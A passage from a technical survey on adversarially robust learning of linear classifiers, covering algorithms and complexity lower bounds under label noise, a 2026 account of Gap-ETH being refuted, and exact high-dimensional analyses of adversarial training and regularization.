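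## The computing cost of learning robustly from noisy labels

With unlimited computing time, a learner could choose the linear classifier with the fewest robust errors on its training set, and a number of examples proportional to d would be enough. Finding that classifier is easy when it makes no robust errors. When some training labels are wrong, the computing time needed depends on how the wrong labels are arranged.

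### Robustly separable data

The adversarial perceptron's number of updates can grow as the inverse square of the gap between the attainable margin and the budget ε. This gap can be exponentially small in the number of bits needed to write down the data. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, avoid this dependence with the ellipsoid method:

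1. Keep an ellipsoid in the space of weight vectors that is known to contain the robust classifiers, and let w be its centre.
2. Attack w on every training example. If every attack fails, return w.
3. If some attacked example z gives y⟨w,z⟩ ≤ 0, discard every w′ with y⟨w′,z⟩ ≤ y⟨w,z⟩, since a robust classifier must have y⟨w′,z⟩ > 0. Enclose what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

For the ellipsoid method, on the order of d²b rounds is enough, where b is the number of bits needed to write down a solution and the examples. The method uses the vector yz to cut away half of the remaining candidates, whereas the adversarial perceptron adds yz to w.

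The method only needs a procedure that finds a successful attack whenever one exists, so it isn't limited to l_p balls. The set of possible changes need not be convex, because a linear classifier that is right on a set of points is also right on their convex hull. Montasser and colleagues mention rotations and translations of images as possible cases. The learner must efficiently tell whether a point lies in the hull and, if not, find a plane that separates the two. Montasser and colleagues also show that anyone who can compute the robust loss efficiently can solve an approximate version of this separation problem, so the requirement is close to the weakest possible.

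### Labels flipped at random

Suppose that some linear classifier withstands every attack of size ε on the true labels, and that each label is then flipped independently with probability ρ < 1/2. No classifier can have a robust error below ρ. The hinge loss is a poor measure of robust error here because a good classifier's loss on a flipped example grows with the example's distance from the boundary, even though the most distant examples are the hardest to attack.

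Montasser and colleagues restrict w to ||w||_q ≤ 1 and change the loss of an example with score s = y⟨w,x⟩ to

- (1 − λ)(1 − s/ε) if s ≤ ε,
- λ(1 − s/ε) if s > ε,

with λ slightly above ρ. For λ = 0 this is a hinge loss that reaches zero at s = ε. For λ > 0 the loss keeps falling beyond that point and becomes negative, which rewards correct examples far from the boundary. On average, the reward cancels the extra penalty for flipped ones. The table shows this for ρ = λ = 0.2.

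| Score under the true label | Loss, label intact (80%) | Loss, label flipped (20%) | Average | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3ε | −0.4 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| ε | 0 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −ε | 1.6 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.6 |

The average loss is constant for true scores of at least ε and rises as the score falls below ε, much like a hinge loss on clean labels. The new loss is also convex, so stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent adapted to the l_q norm, can minimize it for any attack norm. The algorithm reaches a robust error of ρ + a and runs in time polynomial in d, 1/a, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2ρ).

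The learner has to know or guess ρ to set λ. The guarantee also holds only for attacks of size (1 − c)ε, where c is any positive constant. The paper states its main theorem for the full budget ε, but proves it only for the smaller one.

### An arbitrary fraction of wrong labels

The cancellation fails if the wrong labels are concentrated in places where they do the most harm. Let OPT be the lowest robust error that any linear classifier achieves at budget ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, by known hardness results, reaching OPT + a is intractable when the errors can be arbitrary. They therefore relax the goal in two ways. The learner has to withstand only attacks of size (1 − ν)ε, and its robust error may exceed OPT by a constant factor:

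robust error of w at budget (1 − ν)ε ≤ (1 + β)·OPT + a.

For example, suppose that the inputs have l_p norm at most 1, as before, that ε = 0.5, and that the best linear classifier has a robust error of 2%. With ν = β = 0.1, the learner must find a classifier with a robust error of at most 2.2% + a against attacks of size 0.45. The learner must also be proper, meaning it must return a linear classifier.

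Since robust error equals margin error, any online learner that makes few margin mistakes on clean data can serve as a subroutine. Let M be its mistake bound for data on which some classifier withstands attacks of size ε, counting a mistake whenever the current w fails at the smaller budget. The algorithm draws a training set and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of examples.
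2. Run the online learner on the list to get w, and let T be the set of training examples on which w fails at the smaller budget.
3. If T is empty, return w. Otherwise toss a coin. On heads, return w. On tails, add a random example from T to the list and go back to step 2.
4. After M + 1 additions, stop and return w.

A training example is bad if the best classifier fails on it at budget ε, and good otherwise. Bad examples could mislead the online learner, and the algorithm avoids them only by chance. While w's error is above (1 + β)·OPT, the set T is at least 1 + β times as large as the set of bad examples, so a random draw from T is good with probability at least β/2. Including the coin toss, the algorithm continues with a good example with probability at least β/4. The online learner makes a mistake on each example added and can make at most M mistakes on good ones, so a run that adds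 only good examples must produce a w with error at most (1 + β)·OPT before the list exceeds M examples. The coin toss then leads the algorithm to return that w with probability 1/2.

A run thus succeeds with probability at least (β/4)^(M+1). Repeating it about (4/β)^(M+1) times and keeping the w with the fewest robust training errors makes success likely. With the mistake bounds of the p-norm algorithms described earlier, the costs are as follows, up to constant factors in the sample sizes:

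| Attack | Examples | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| fixed p ≥ 2 | p/(a²ν²ε²) | (1/β)^O(p/(ν²ε²)) · poly(d/a) |
| p = ∞ | log d/(a²ν²ε²) | d^O(log(1/β)/(ν²ε²)) · poly(1/a) |

With ν and β fixed at 0.1, these times become 2^O(1/ε²)·poly(d/a) and d^O(1/ε²)·poly(1/a). For l_∞ attacks, d becomes the base of the exponential because M is proportional to log d, and 2^(c·log₂ d) = d^c.

The adversarial perceptron qualifies as the online learner for Euclidean attacks, so its mistake bound M can be used to estimate the number of runs. If ε = 0.5 and the learner only has to withstand attacks of half that size, the refined bound from the section on mistake bounds is M = 15. Allowing twice the best error (β = 1) then takes about 4¹⁶, or 4 billion, runs. If the learner has to withstand attacks of size 0.4 with β = 0.1, M is 85 and the bound is about 10¹³⁸ runs. The algorithm is polynomial in d for a fixed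 budget, but it is a theoretical result and nobody could run it at such settings.

### The lower bound for l_∞ attacks

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their l_∞ running time. For some small constant ν, no proper learner with an error factor of 1.5 runs in time f(1/ε)·d^o(1/ε²)·poly(1/a), whatever the function f. The bound also holds with any constant below 2 in place of 1.5. The result leaves open whether a learner could be much faster if it had to withstand only a small fraction of the perturbation budget, such as a tenth.

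The proof depends on the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH), which concerns 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of clauses with at most three variables each. According to Gap-ETH, no algorithm running in time 2^o(n) can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

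Earlier work had shown that Gap-ETH implies that a problem called Label Cover is hard. An instance has k left-hand vertices, each of which is assigned one of many labels. Each right-hand vertex is joined to Δ left-hand vertices and is satisfied if their labels all map to the same value. Trying every labelling takes time n^O(k), where n now denotes the size of the instance. Under Gap-ETH, no algorithm with running time f(k)·n^o(k) can distinguish instances in which some labelling satisfies every right-hand vertex from instances in which, under every labelling, few right-hand vertices have even two neighbours whose labels map to the same value.

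The proof turns Label Cover into a learning problem by creating one feature for every pair of a left-hand vertex and a label. A labelling corresponds to a classifier with weight 1/k on each of the k chosen pairs, so that ||w||₁ = 1. Each example assigns random signs to the possible values at the right-hand vertices, and every feature takes the sign of the value its label maps to.

If the labelling satisfies every constraint, the labels chosen at Δ neighbouring vertices share a sign. The score is then a sum of k/Δ independent terms of ±Δ/k, and its typical size is √(Δ/k). If the neighbours disagree, the score is a sum of k independent terms of ±1/k, and its typical size is √(1/k). For k = 100 and Δ = 4, these sizes are 0.2 and 0.1. The score of a satisfying labelling therefore exceeds a margin of order 1/√k more often, and the full construction turns this difference into a gap between error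 rates. Since ε is of order 1/√k, 1/ε² is of order k, so a learner with running time d^o(1/ε²) would solve Label Cover in time f(k)·n^o(k).

Earlier reductions used examples that involved only a few of the nonzero weights at a time. They could not produce margins larger than about 1/k, which is too small for this bound.

### Gap-ETH after October 2026

Gap-ETH is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm in October 2026 that solves 3SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) that 3SAT takes time exponential in n. It also refutes Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides exactly whether a formula is satisfiable can also distinguish satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable.

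The construction of Diakonikolas and colleagues is still correct, and a much faster l_∞ learner would still give a much faster algorithm for Label Cover. But the reason to think that no such algorithm exists is gone. The new 3SAT algorithms do not themselves provide a faster learner, because the reduction turns fast learners into fast 3SAT algorithms, not 3SAT algorithms into learners.

The refutation has had no practical effect on solving 3SAT so far. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The running time the proof guarantees beats trying all assignments only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. But the learning lower bound concerns growth rates, so it needs a true assumption about them.

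Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is consistent with the new algorithms. The hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(L^(1−c)) for satisfiability problems of length L, for every constant c > 0. They show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. Their general theorem covers reductions in which the size or parameter of the new problem grows as a fixed power of the formula's size. The l_∞ bound has a different form, with d in the base and 1/ε² in the exponent, multiplied by an arbitrary function f.

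Another candidate that preserves bounds of this form is a hypothesis by Szeider, described by Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, about finding a set of k mutually connected vertices, one from each row of a k-by-k grid. It implies that finding k mutually connected vertices in a general graph takes more than F(k)·n^o(k) time. However, the hypothesis is about solving a problem exactly, while the learning bound needs a version of Label Cover that is hard even to approximate. Szeider's hypothesis is not known to supply one.

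The l_∞ algorithm therefore now has no established matching lower bound, and the claim that l_∞ attacks are provably harder than Euclidean ones is no longer supported. The lower bound for fixed p, from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also assumed ETH, so it too needs a new basis. Because it already allowed a small loss in the exponent, it is more likely than the l_∞ bound to be provable under the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

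### What adversarial training guarantees

Most people would run gradient descent on the robust loss rather than repeat an algorithm billions of times. In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) studied how well this works when an arbitrary fraction of the labels is wrong. Their guarantees are weaker than those of Diakonikolas and colleagues, but training takes polynomial time.

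In the simplest case, the data still have a margin. The inputs have l_p norm at most 1, and all of them, including the mislabelled ones, lie at an l_p distance of at least γ from the best robust classifier's boundary. For p ≥ 2 and an attack budget of (1 − ν)γ, adversarial training with the logistic loss reaches a robust error of order OPT/(νγ), up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the best possible robust error. With γ = 0.5 and ν = 0.2, this is ten times OPT, ignoring these factors and constants.

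Most noisy data have no such margin. Zou and colleagues therefore also consider input distributions, such as the Gaussian, that are spread out in every direction and put neither too much nor too little probability near the boundary of any linear classifier. The table gives their bounds on the robust error, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss used in training | Euclidean attack | l_∞ attack, worst case |
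|---|---|---|
| convex, such as logistic | √OPT | d^(1/4)·√OPT + d^(1/2)·OPT |
| sigmoidal | OPT | d^(1/4)·OPT |

The square root comes from a trade-off in the convex loss. To make the loss small for every correct example that has a distance of at least t to spare after the attack, we scale the best classifier's weights up to a length of about 1/t. Each misclassified example then has a loss of about 1/t, and together they contribute about OPT/t. Correct examples with less than t to spare also have a substantial loss, and they make up a fraction of about t, so they contribute about t. The sum OPT/t + t is smallest at t = √OPT, where it equals 2√OPT.

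For p > 2, a band of l_p width t around the boundary can be up to d^(1/2−1/p) times as wide in Euclidean distance and contains correspondingly more examples. Repeating the calculation gives an error of order

d^(1/4−1/(2p))·√OPT + d^(1/2−1/p)·OPT.

Ignoring constants, the bound is about 1% for a Euclidean attack and 11% for an l_∞ attack when d = 10,000 and OPT = 0.01%.

The sigmoidal loss levels off for badly misclassified examples, so a few wrong labels can't dominate the total loss. The loss is not convex, and the learner must rescale w after every step to keep ||w||_q = 1. The dimension factor in the learner's bound is d^(1/4−1/(2p))·√||w*||₂, where w* is the best robust classifier, scaled so that ||w*||_q = 1. This factor is close to 1 if the weights of w* are all of similar size and is largest if w* uses a single feature.

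For l_∞ attacks, the sigmoidal theorem has severe conditions. It requires a budget of at most order d^(−3/4) and a clean error for w* of at most order ε/d. In 10,000 dimensions, with features of standard deviation 1, this means a budget of about 0.001 and one wrong label in ten million, ignoring constants. For Euclidean attacks, neither limit depends on d. The convex result, however, requires all inputs to have length at most 1. Inputs this short can't keep a fixed amount of spread in every direction as d grows, so the result's constants can't really be independent of d in the Euclidean case. The sigmoidal theorem does not need bounded inputs.

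### Knowing the distribution of the inputs

If the inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, a learner can get within a small additive error of the best classifier, with no constant factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm is of little use for such data. Gaussian inputs with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate have length about √d, so scaling them to length 1 shrinks the budget to ε/√d and raises the running time to 2^O(d/ε²).

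The standard method for Gaussian inputs is polynomial regression, which finds a polynomial P that minimizes the average of |P(x) − y|, with labels of 0 and 1, and predicts 1 wherever P exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be nearly as accurate as the best linear one, but its boundary may pass close to a large share of the inputs. An attacker can then change its predictions by slightly altering those inputs, even though the linear classifiers it is compared with are robust.

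*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, by Lange and Vasilyan, fixes this for linear classifiers under a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Their algorithm adds constraints that limit how often the predictions change under random noise, and then flips the labels of isolated points. A point is isolated if more than 80% of its randomly chosen neighbours get a different prediction. A linear classifier has no isolated points, since at least half of the random neighbours of any input lie on the same side of the boundary as the input.

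When the excess ordinary error is of order a, the probability that an input lies within Euclidean distance ε of the decision boundary is of order ε + a. Adding this prediction-change risk to the ordinary error gives an upper bound on the robust risk. The running time, like the number of examples given earlier, is d^Õ(1/a²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

The corrector does not work for more general classifiers. If the positive region is a band between two parallel planes much closer together than ε, every point in it is isolated, so the corrector erases the band. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a different method that covers every classifier with a small boundary under Gaussian inputs. A boundary is small in this sense if an input lies within Euclidean distance r of it with probability at most Kr, for every r. K is of order 1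 for linear classifiers and balls, √(log m) for intersections of m half-spaces, and d^(1/4) for convex sets.

For a given ε, their algorithm competes with the most accurate classifier of this kind. Its ordinary error is at most a higher, and the probability of an input within ε of its boundary is of order Kε, without the extra a. The running time is

d^Õ(K²/a² + K⁴ε²/a⁴),

which reduces to d^Õ(K²/a²) when Kε is at most of order a. Setting a = Kε gives a robust risk of at most the best ordinary error in the class plus order Kε, in time d^Õ(1/ε²). For linear classifiers, the extra term is close to unavoidable. With ε = 0.1, about 8% of Gaussian inputs lie within reach of any boundary through the origin.

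Computing a polynomial's highest and lowest values in each perturbation ball is NP-hard in general, which is an obstacle to the natural approach of fitting a polynomial while penalizing the difference between these values. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, s) with one extra coordinate s, an idea they credit to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. They predict with Q(x, 0) and use Q(x, ε) and Q(x, −ε) as upper and lower limits on the values of Q(·, 0) in the ball around x.

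These limits are valid if Q rises at least as fast in s as it can change in any direction of x. For any point z in the ball, going from (x, ε) to (z, 0) reduces s, which lowers Q by at least as much as the move from x to z can raise it, so Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε). The lower limit follows in the same way. The condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, so the learner can impose it during training, although it uses a slightly relaxed version and smooths the polynomial afterwards. If the learner then predicts 1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a random threshold between 0 and 1, an attack can change the prediction at x only when the threshold falls between the two limits. The learner keeps the average distance between these limits at order Kε.

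The exponents are still large. With a = 0.1 and K = 1, 1/a² is 100. But there is good evidence that exponents this large are close to necessary for the class as a whole, even without an attacker. A lower bound of d^Ω(K²/a²), which does not depend on ETH, applies to all statistical query algorithms. These algorithms use the data only through estimated averages, and they include most known learning methods. For linear classifiers alone, Lange and colleagues point to an earlier learner for Gaussian inputs that returns a linear classifier, which automatically has a small boundary.

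Both distributional results concern Euclidean attacks. An l_∞ ball of radius ε fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius ε√d, so the results also give some protection against l_∞ attacks, but only when ε is well below 1/√d.

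## Exact predictions for random high-dimensional data

The sample and time bounds so far cover whole classes of data sets, so the hardest data set in each class determines them. Another approach assumes a random model of the data and calculates what typically happens as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow with n/d fixed. In many such models, the attainable margin and the robust risk converge to values that do not vary from sample to sample and can be calculated exactly, including constants.

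### How many random labels a robust classifier can fit

Suppose each input has d independent standard normal coordinates and a coin flip decides its label. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many such examples a linear classifier can fit with a Euclidean margin of κ. The largest possible ratio is

n/d = 1/F(κ), where F(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ),

and Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal. A classifier with a margin above κ withstands every Euclidean change of size κ, so this is also its capacity under an attack budget of ε = κ. The capacity is 2 at ε = 0, 0.96 at 0.5, 0.52 at 1 and 0.20 at 2. These inputs have length about √d, so in 10,000 dimensions a budget of 1 is only 1% of an input's length, and it still cuts the capacity to about a quarter.

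Gardner's problem concerned the storage of patterns in a neural network. Stojnic (2013) explains in *Another look at the Gardner problem* that a positive κ was meant to help the network recover a stored pattern from a slightly corrupted copy, which is similar to its use here.

Gardner's derivation used the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous, and mathematicians later proved the result. Stojnic gives a simpler proof, which in outline goes as follows:

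1. Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. Because the labels are random, the zᵢ are again standard Gaussian vectors. For a unit vector w chosen without looking at the data, the scores ⟨w,zᵢ⟩ are independent standard normal numbers.
2. Each score falls short of κ by some amount, or by 0 if it exceeds κ. The average squared shortfall is F(κ), so the n shortfalls form a vector of length about √(nF(κ)).
3. By choosing w after seeing the data, the learner can make up a shortfall of length about √d, and no more. Hence the condition nF(κ) < d.

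Step 3 uses Gordon's comparison inequality for Gaussian processes. It replaces the nd random numbers in the data with two random vectors, one with an entry for each example and one with an entry for each feature. Above the capacity, one application of the inequality shows that no w reaches the margin κ. Below the capacity, a second application shows that some w does, provided κ is positive. A positive κ allows the condition that w has length 1 to be relaxed to length at most 1, which makes the problem convex.

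Fitting random labels does not help on new data. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1, some classifier withstands every attack on about 5,000 training examples, but its robust risk on fresh examples is Φ(1), or 84%, because the score of a fresh example is standard normal whatever its label. A large attainable margin on the training set is therefore weak evidence of robustness when n is less than d.

The capacity is a limit for large d. At ε = 0, Thomas Cover's counting formula gives the exact probability of separability for every n and d. For d = 100, the boundary in this limit is 200 examples, but 180 examples are separable with probability 93% and 220 with probability 9%. For d = 1,000, the probabilities at 1,800 and 2,200 examples are within 0.01 percentage points of 100% and 0%.

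### Scaling the budget with the dimension

As the dimension d grows, an l_∞ budget has to shrink, while a Euclidean budget can stay fixed. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) explain why in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. If w has length 1, its scores on Gaussian inputs are of order 1 in any dimension, but an l_∞ attack with budget ε lowers them by ε||w||₁. For a unit vector whose weights are spread out like Gaussian numbers, ||w||₁ is about 0.8√d. In 10,000 dimensions, a budget of 0.1 therefore lowers every score by about 8, eight times the typical score. With ε = c/√d, the attack lowers the scores by only about 0.8c in any dimension, so spread-out weights can keep a positive margin.

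For a general norm the matching budget is

ε_p = c·d^(1/p − 1/2),

which is √d·c for l_1 and simply c for l_2. This is the rule that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proposed for comparing attacks, with ε_∞ = c/√d.

### Where Gaussian classes stop being robustly separable

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, replace the random labels with two Gaussian classes, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. The class means are μ and −μ, where μ has length V, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. They prove that the probability that some linear classifier withstands every attack on the training set tends to 1 when n/d is below a threshold and to 0 when n/d is above it.

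For Euclidean attacks, their formula is equivalent to

n/d = max over u of (1 − u²)/F(ε − uV),

where u is the cosine of the angle between w and μ. Pointing w towards μ adds uV to the average score of every example, which offsets part of the attack. Only the perpendicular part of w, of length √(1 − u²), remains free to fit the noise. When V = 0, the best u is 0 and Gardner's formula returns.

For other norms, the threshold depends on how closely a w with a limited ||w||_q can line up with a random direction. The general theorem takes a minimum here, but it should take a maximum, as the paper's worked examples do. The entries of μ now matter as well as its length. The next table gives numerical solutions of the equations for V = 1 and a μ with Gaussian entries, with random labels for comparison.

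| Budget c | Labels | Threshold under l_1 | Under l_2 | Under l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | two classes | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | random | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | two classes | 0.98 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| 1 | random | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 | two classes | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.11 |

The norms rank in the same order as they did earlier with rescaled budgets, and l_1 attacks are the hardest to withstand. The weights also follow the patterns that the theory of the attainable margin γ_p predicts. With random labels and c = 1, almost half the weights are exactly zero at the l_∞ threshold, and roughly 70% have the maximum absolute value at the l_1 threshold.

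For the Euclidean entry for two classes at c = 1, the attacker's budget of 1 equals the length of μ. The attacker can therefore move the centre of each class to the origin, so no linear classifier can do better than chance on fresh attacked inputs. A training set of up to 0.72d examples is still robustly separable, so robust separability of the training data does not guarantee robustness on new inputs.

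### How the training budget changes accuracy

On the same Gaussian classes, a linear classifier w has the robust accuracy

Φ((⟨w,μ⟩ − ε||w||_q)/||w||₂),

and its clean accuracy is the same expression with ε = 0. Predicting both therefore takes only three numbers: the alignment of w with μ, its length, and its l_q norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find them in four steps. They first remove the attack with the closed form. They then rewrite training as a minimization over w and a maximization over one new variable per example, so that the random data enter only through a product of the two. A version of Gordon's inequality for convex problems replaces this product with two random vectors, as in Gardner's problem. What remains is an optimization over a handful of scalars, which a computer solves quickly.

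Under Euclidean attack, the accuracy formula simplifies to Φ(uV − ε). Clean and robust accuracy then depend on w only through u, so in this model the classifier with the best clean accuracy also has the best robust accuracy at every attack budget.

The training budget still matters because it changes u. With V = 1 and n/d = 1.5, the data remain robustly separable up to a budget of about 0.5. Up to that budget, gradient descent tends to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, whose clean accuracy is 71%. Beyond it, the robust loss has a finite minimizer, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that clean accuracy improves as the training budget grows. The minimizer shrinks to zero when the budget reaches the length of the average of the zᵢ, here 1.29. Just before that, all the examples have nearly the same influence on w, which points along their average. Averaging all the examples cancels more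 noise than relying on the few closest to the boundary, so clean accuracy rises to 78%, and accuracy against attacks of size 0.5 rises from 52% to 61%. A learner who knew μ would reach 84% on clean data and 69% under these attacks.

For l_∞ attacks the curve is less regular. As the training budget grows, clean accuracy first falls while the data are robustly separable, then rises, then falls again from a point that depends on n/d. During the first fall, training converges to the classifier with the largest mixed-norm margin, which moves away from the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin as ε grows. The last fall occurs because, shortly before w shrinks to zero, the attack has cancelled every feature except those with the largest averages, so the classifier discards most of the signal.

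Under l_1 attack the pattern is similar, but the final classifier gives every feature the same absolute weight, regardless of how informative it is. At n/d = 1.5 this classifier has a clean accuracy of about 73%, compared with 78% for averaging.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi checked the predictions on data with d = 400, averaging 100 trials per point, and the curves fit closely. For l_1 attacks they used a convex solver, because each gradient of ||w||_∞ changes only one weight, which makes gradient descent extremely slow. The rises and falls appear in curves plotted for means with Gaussian entries, so they might not occur for every μ.

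Taheri and colleagues independently obtained similar results with the same comparison method. Their analysis also covers a second data model, in which Gaussian inputs get their labels from a linear score, possibly with noise. They add a small penalty on ||w||₂² to the training loss, which keeps the minimizer finite, so one set of equations covers both separable and non-separable data. They conjecture a robust separability threshold but do not prove it.

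They also let the training budget differ from the attacker's budget at test time. For l_∞ attacks on Gaussian classes with the hinge loss, the best training budget is typically larger than the attacker's, and the excess grows as n/d shrinks. Similarly, in the Euclidean example above, training with a budget near 1.29 beats training with 0.5 against attacks of size 0.5. Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy at moderate n/d, but hurts it when data are plentiful. At very small n/d, their plots show no visible effect of the training budget on clean accuracy, whereas Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi report that adversarial training reduces it throughout the separable range.

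In these models, both clean and robust error fall steadily as n/d grows. Neither group saw the double descent that can occur in linear regression, where test error peaks near the point at which the model begins to fit the training data perfectly and then falls again. For Euclidean attacks with budgets up to 1, Taheri and colleagues prove that the robust error tends to the lowest possible value as n/d goes to infinity.

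### When clean and robust error conflict

Clean and robust error conflict only when features differ in how easily an attacker can overwhelm them. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study Gaussian inputs with several blocks of features, each with its own variance. The labels follow a true linear rule, possibly with noise. The attacker's budget limits the weighted Euclidean norm of the perturbation, so it can allow larger changes to some features than to others.

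The robust error is the clean error plus a boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier is right on an input but an attacker can change its answer. The alignment of w with the true rule and an exposure ratio together determine both errors. The exposure ratio is the damage per unit of attack budget divided by the standard deviation of the score. For an ordinary Euclidean attack, the damage per unit of budget is ||w||₂.

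At a fixed exposure, better alignment lowers the clean error and raises the boundary error. Tanner and colleagues describe this as a balance between competing objectives, but the boundary error rises partly because a classifier that is right more often has more correct predictions that an attack can change. The robust error can also be split into the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach, whatever its label, and the probability that an input lies beyond that reach and is misclassified. Exposure alone determines the first part, and better alignment lowers the second. A real conflict therefore arises only if improving the alignment also increases the exposure.

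Two features are enough to produce one. Let the first have standard deviation 1 and the second 0.25, and let the true rule be the sign of x₁ + 4x₂, so both contribute equally to the label. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2.

| Weights | Clean error | Inputs within reach | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), the true rule | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| (1, 1) | 17% | 22% | 30% |
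| (1, 0) | 25% | 16% | 34% |

The second feature is informative but fragile, because the attacker can shift it by most of its standard deviation. Giving it less weight than the true rule does makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on clean data. The classifier should still give the feature some weight.

If all features have the same variance and the attacker can change them equally easily, every w has the same exposure. The training budget can then affect only the alignment, which is nearly as good as possible with enough data. Tanner and colleagues prove that in this case the clean and robust errors of adversarial training differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times d/n, so any benefit vanishes as n/d grows. Conclusions from a single-block model therefore depend heavily on its symmetry.

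With two blocks, the choice of simulated attack in training affects the errors even in the limit of plentiful data. Tanner and colleagues prove, under conditions on the variances, that shifting protection towards the fragile block raises the clean error and lowers the boundary error. The robust error falls if the attack budget is small enough. They find that protecting all features equally already works well, because a shift of the same size matters most in the features with the smallest variance. Experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST showed similar behaviour.

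The effect of the training budget also depends on whether the attack is strongest along the true weights or perpendicular to them. In the perpendicular directions, which consistent attacks exploit, a large enough training budget brought the boundary error to zero in the calculations without reducing clean accuracy, because the classifier learns to put no weight on directions that carry no information about the label. When the attack is strongest along the true weights, too large a training budget makes the robust error worse again, so the learner has to tune the budget.

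### Matching the penalty to the attack

The upper bounds on the number of samples needed suggested penalizing the weights in the norm dual to the attack, but they could not establish how much the choice of norm matters or at what attack budget. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the errors exactly for Gaussian inputs and a true rule whose weights are independent random numbers. The learner minimizes the robust loss plus λΣⱼ|wⱼ|^r, where r sets the type of penalty and λ its strength.

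They compared r = 1, 2 and 3 under l_∞ attack, choosing the best λ for each. The l_1 penalty (r = 1), which matches the attack, gives the lowest robust error when data are scarce and the budget is large. When n/d = 1, the best r moves smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the budget grows, so at intermediate budgets some r strictly between 1 and 2 beats both. Worst-case bounds for a few standard norms could hardly have shown this. Simulations with d = 1,000 agree with the calculated curves.

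The advantage of l_1 at small n/d comes entirely from the boundary error, which tends to zero with the l_1 penalty but not with the other penalties. The l_1 penalty produces sparse weights, with at most n of them nonzero, so ||w||₁ is at most √n·||w||₂. An attack with budget c/√d then lowers the scores by at most c√(n/d) standard deviations, which vanishes as n/d goes to zero. With spread-out weights, the reduction stays near 0.8c standard deviations.

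The benefit of a matched penalty depends on n/d. At c = 0.2, the budget in their comparison, spread-out weights have a boundary error of about 6% as n/d goes to zero. But the clean error is then close to 50% for every penalty, so the robust error is about 50% or 56% depending on the penalty, and neither classifier is useful. The results at n/d = 1 are better evidence for the practical value of a matched penalty.

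The same principle holds for attacks in a weighted Euclidean norm. The dual norm penalizes a classifier weight more heavily if the attacker can change its feature by a larger amount. In the examples plotted by Vilucchio and colleagues, this penalty had the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the attack budget. They also prove an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity for these norms. For a given limit on the penalty, the attack's contribution to the bound is smallest when the penalty's weights match the attack's in this way.

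### Following stochastic gradient descent step by step

The predictions so far describe the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) predicts the whole course of stochastic gradient descent under Euclidean attack. The learner sees each example once, as in the online perceptron, and the inputs come from two Gaussian classes whose features may be correlated. If time is measured in units of d steps, then as d grows, the robust risk during training concentrates around the solution of a system of differential equations, with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

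The equations cover logistic regression, for which a simulation shows the risk curves settling onto the predicted one as d increases. The detailed conclusions, though, concern least squares, where the target is a number instead of a label. There the attacker increases the absolute error on each example by ε||w||₂. If R is half the mean squared error without an attack and all inputs come from one Gaussian class with mean zero, the average robust loss is

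R + ε√(2/π)·√(2R)·||w||₂ + ε²||w||₂²/2.

The gradient of this loss is that of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on ||w||₂², except that the step size and the penalty change during training. Both depend on the ratio of ||w||₂ to the typical error √(2R). For ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| ||w||₂/√(2R) | Step size, relative to the chosen one | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 4.08 |
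| 1 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 0.06 |

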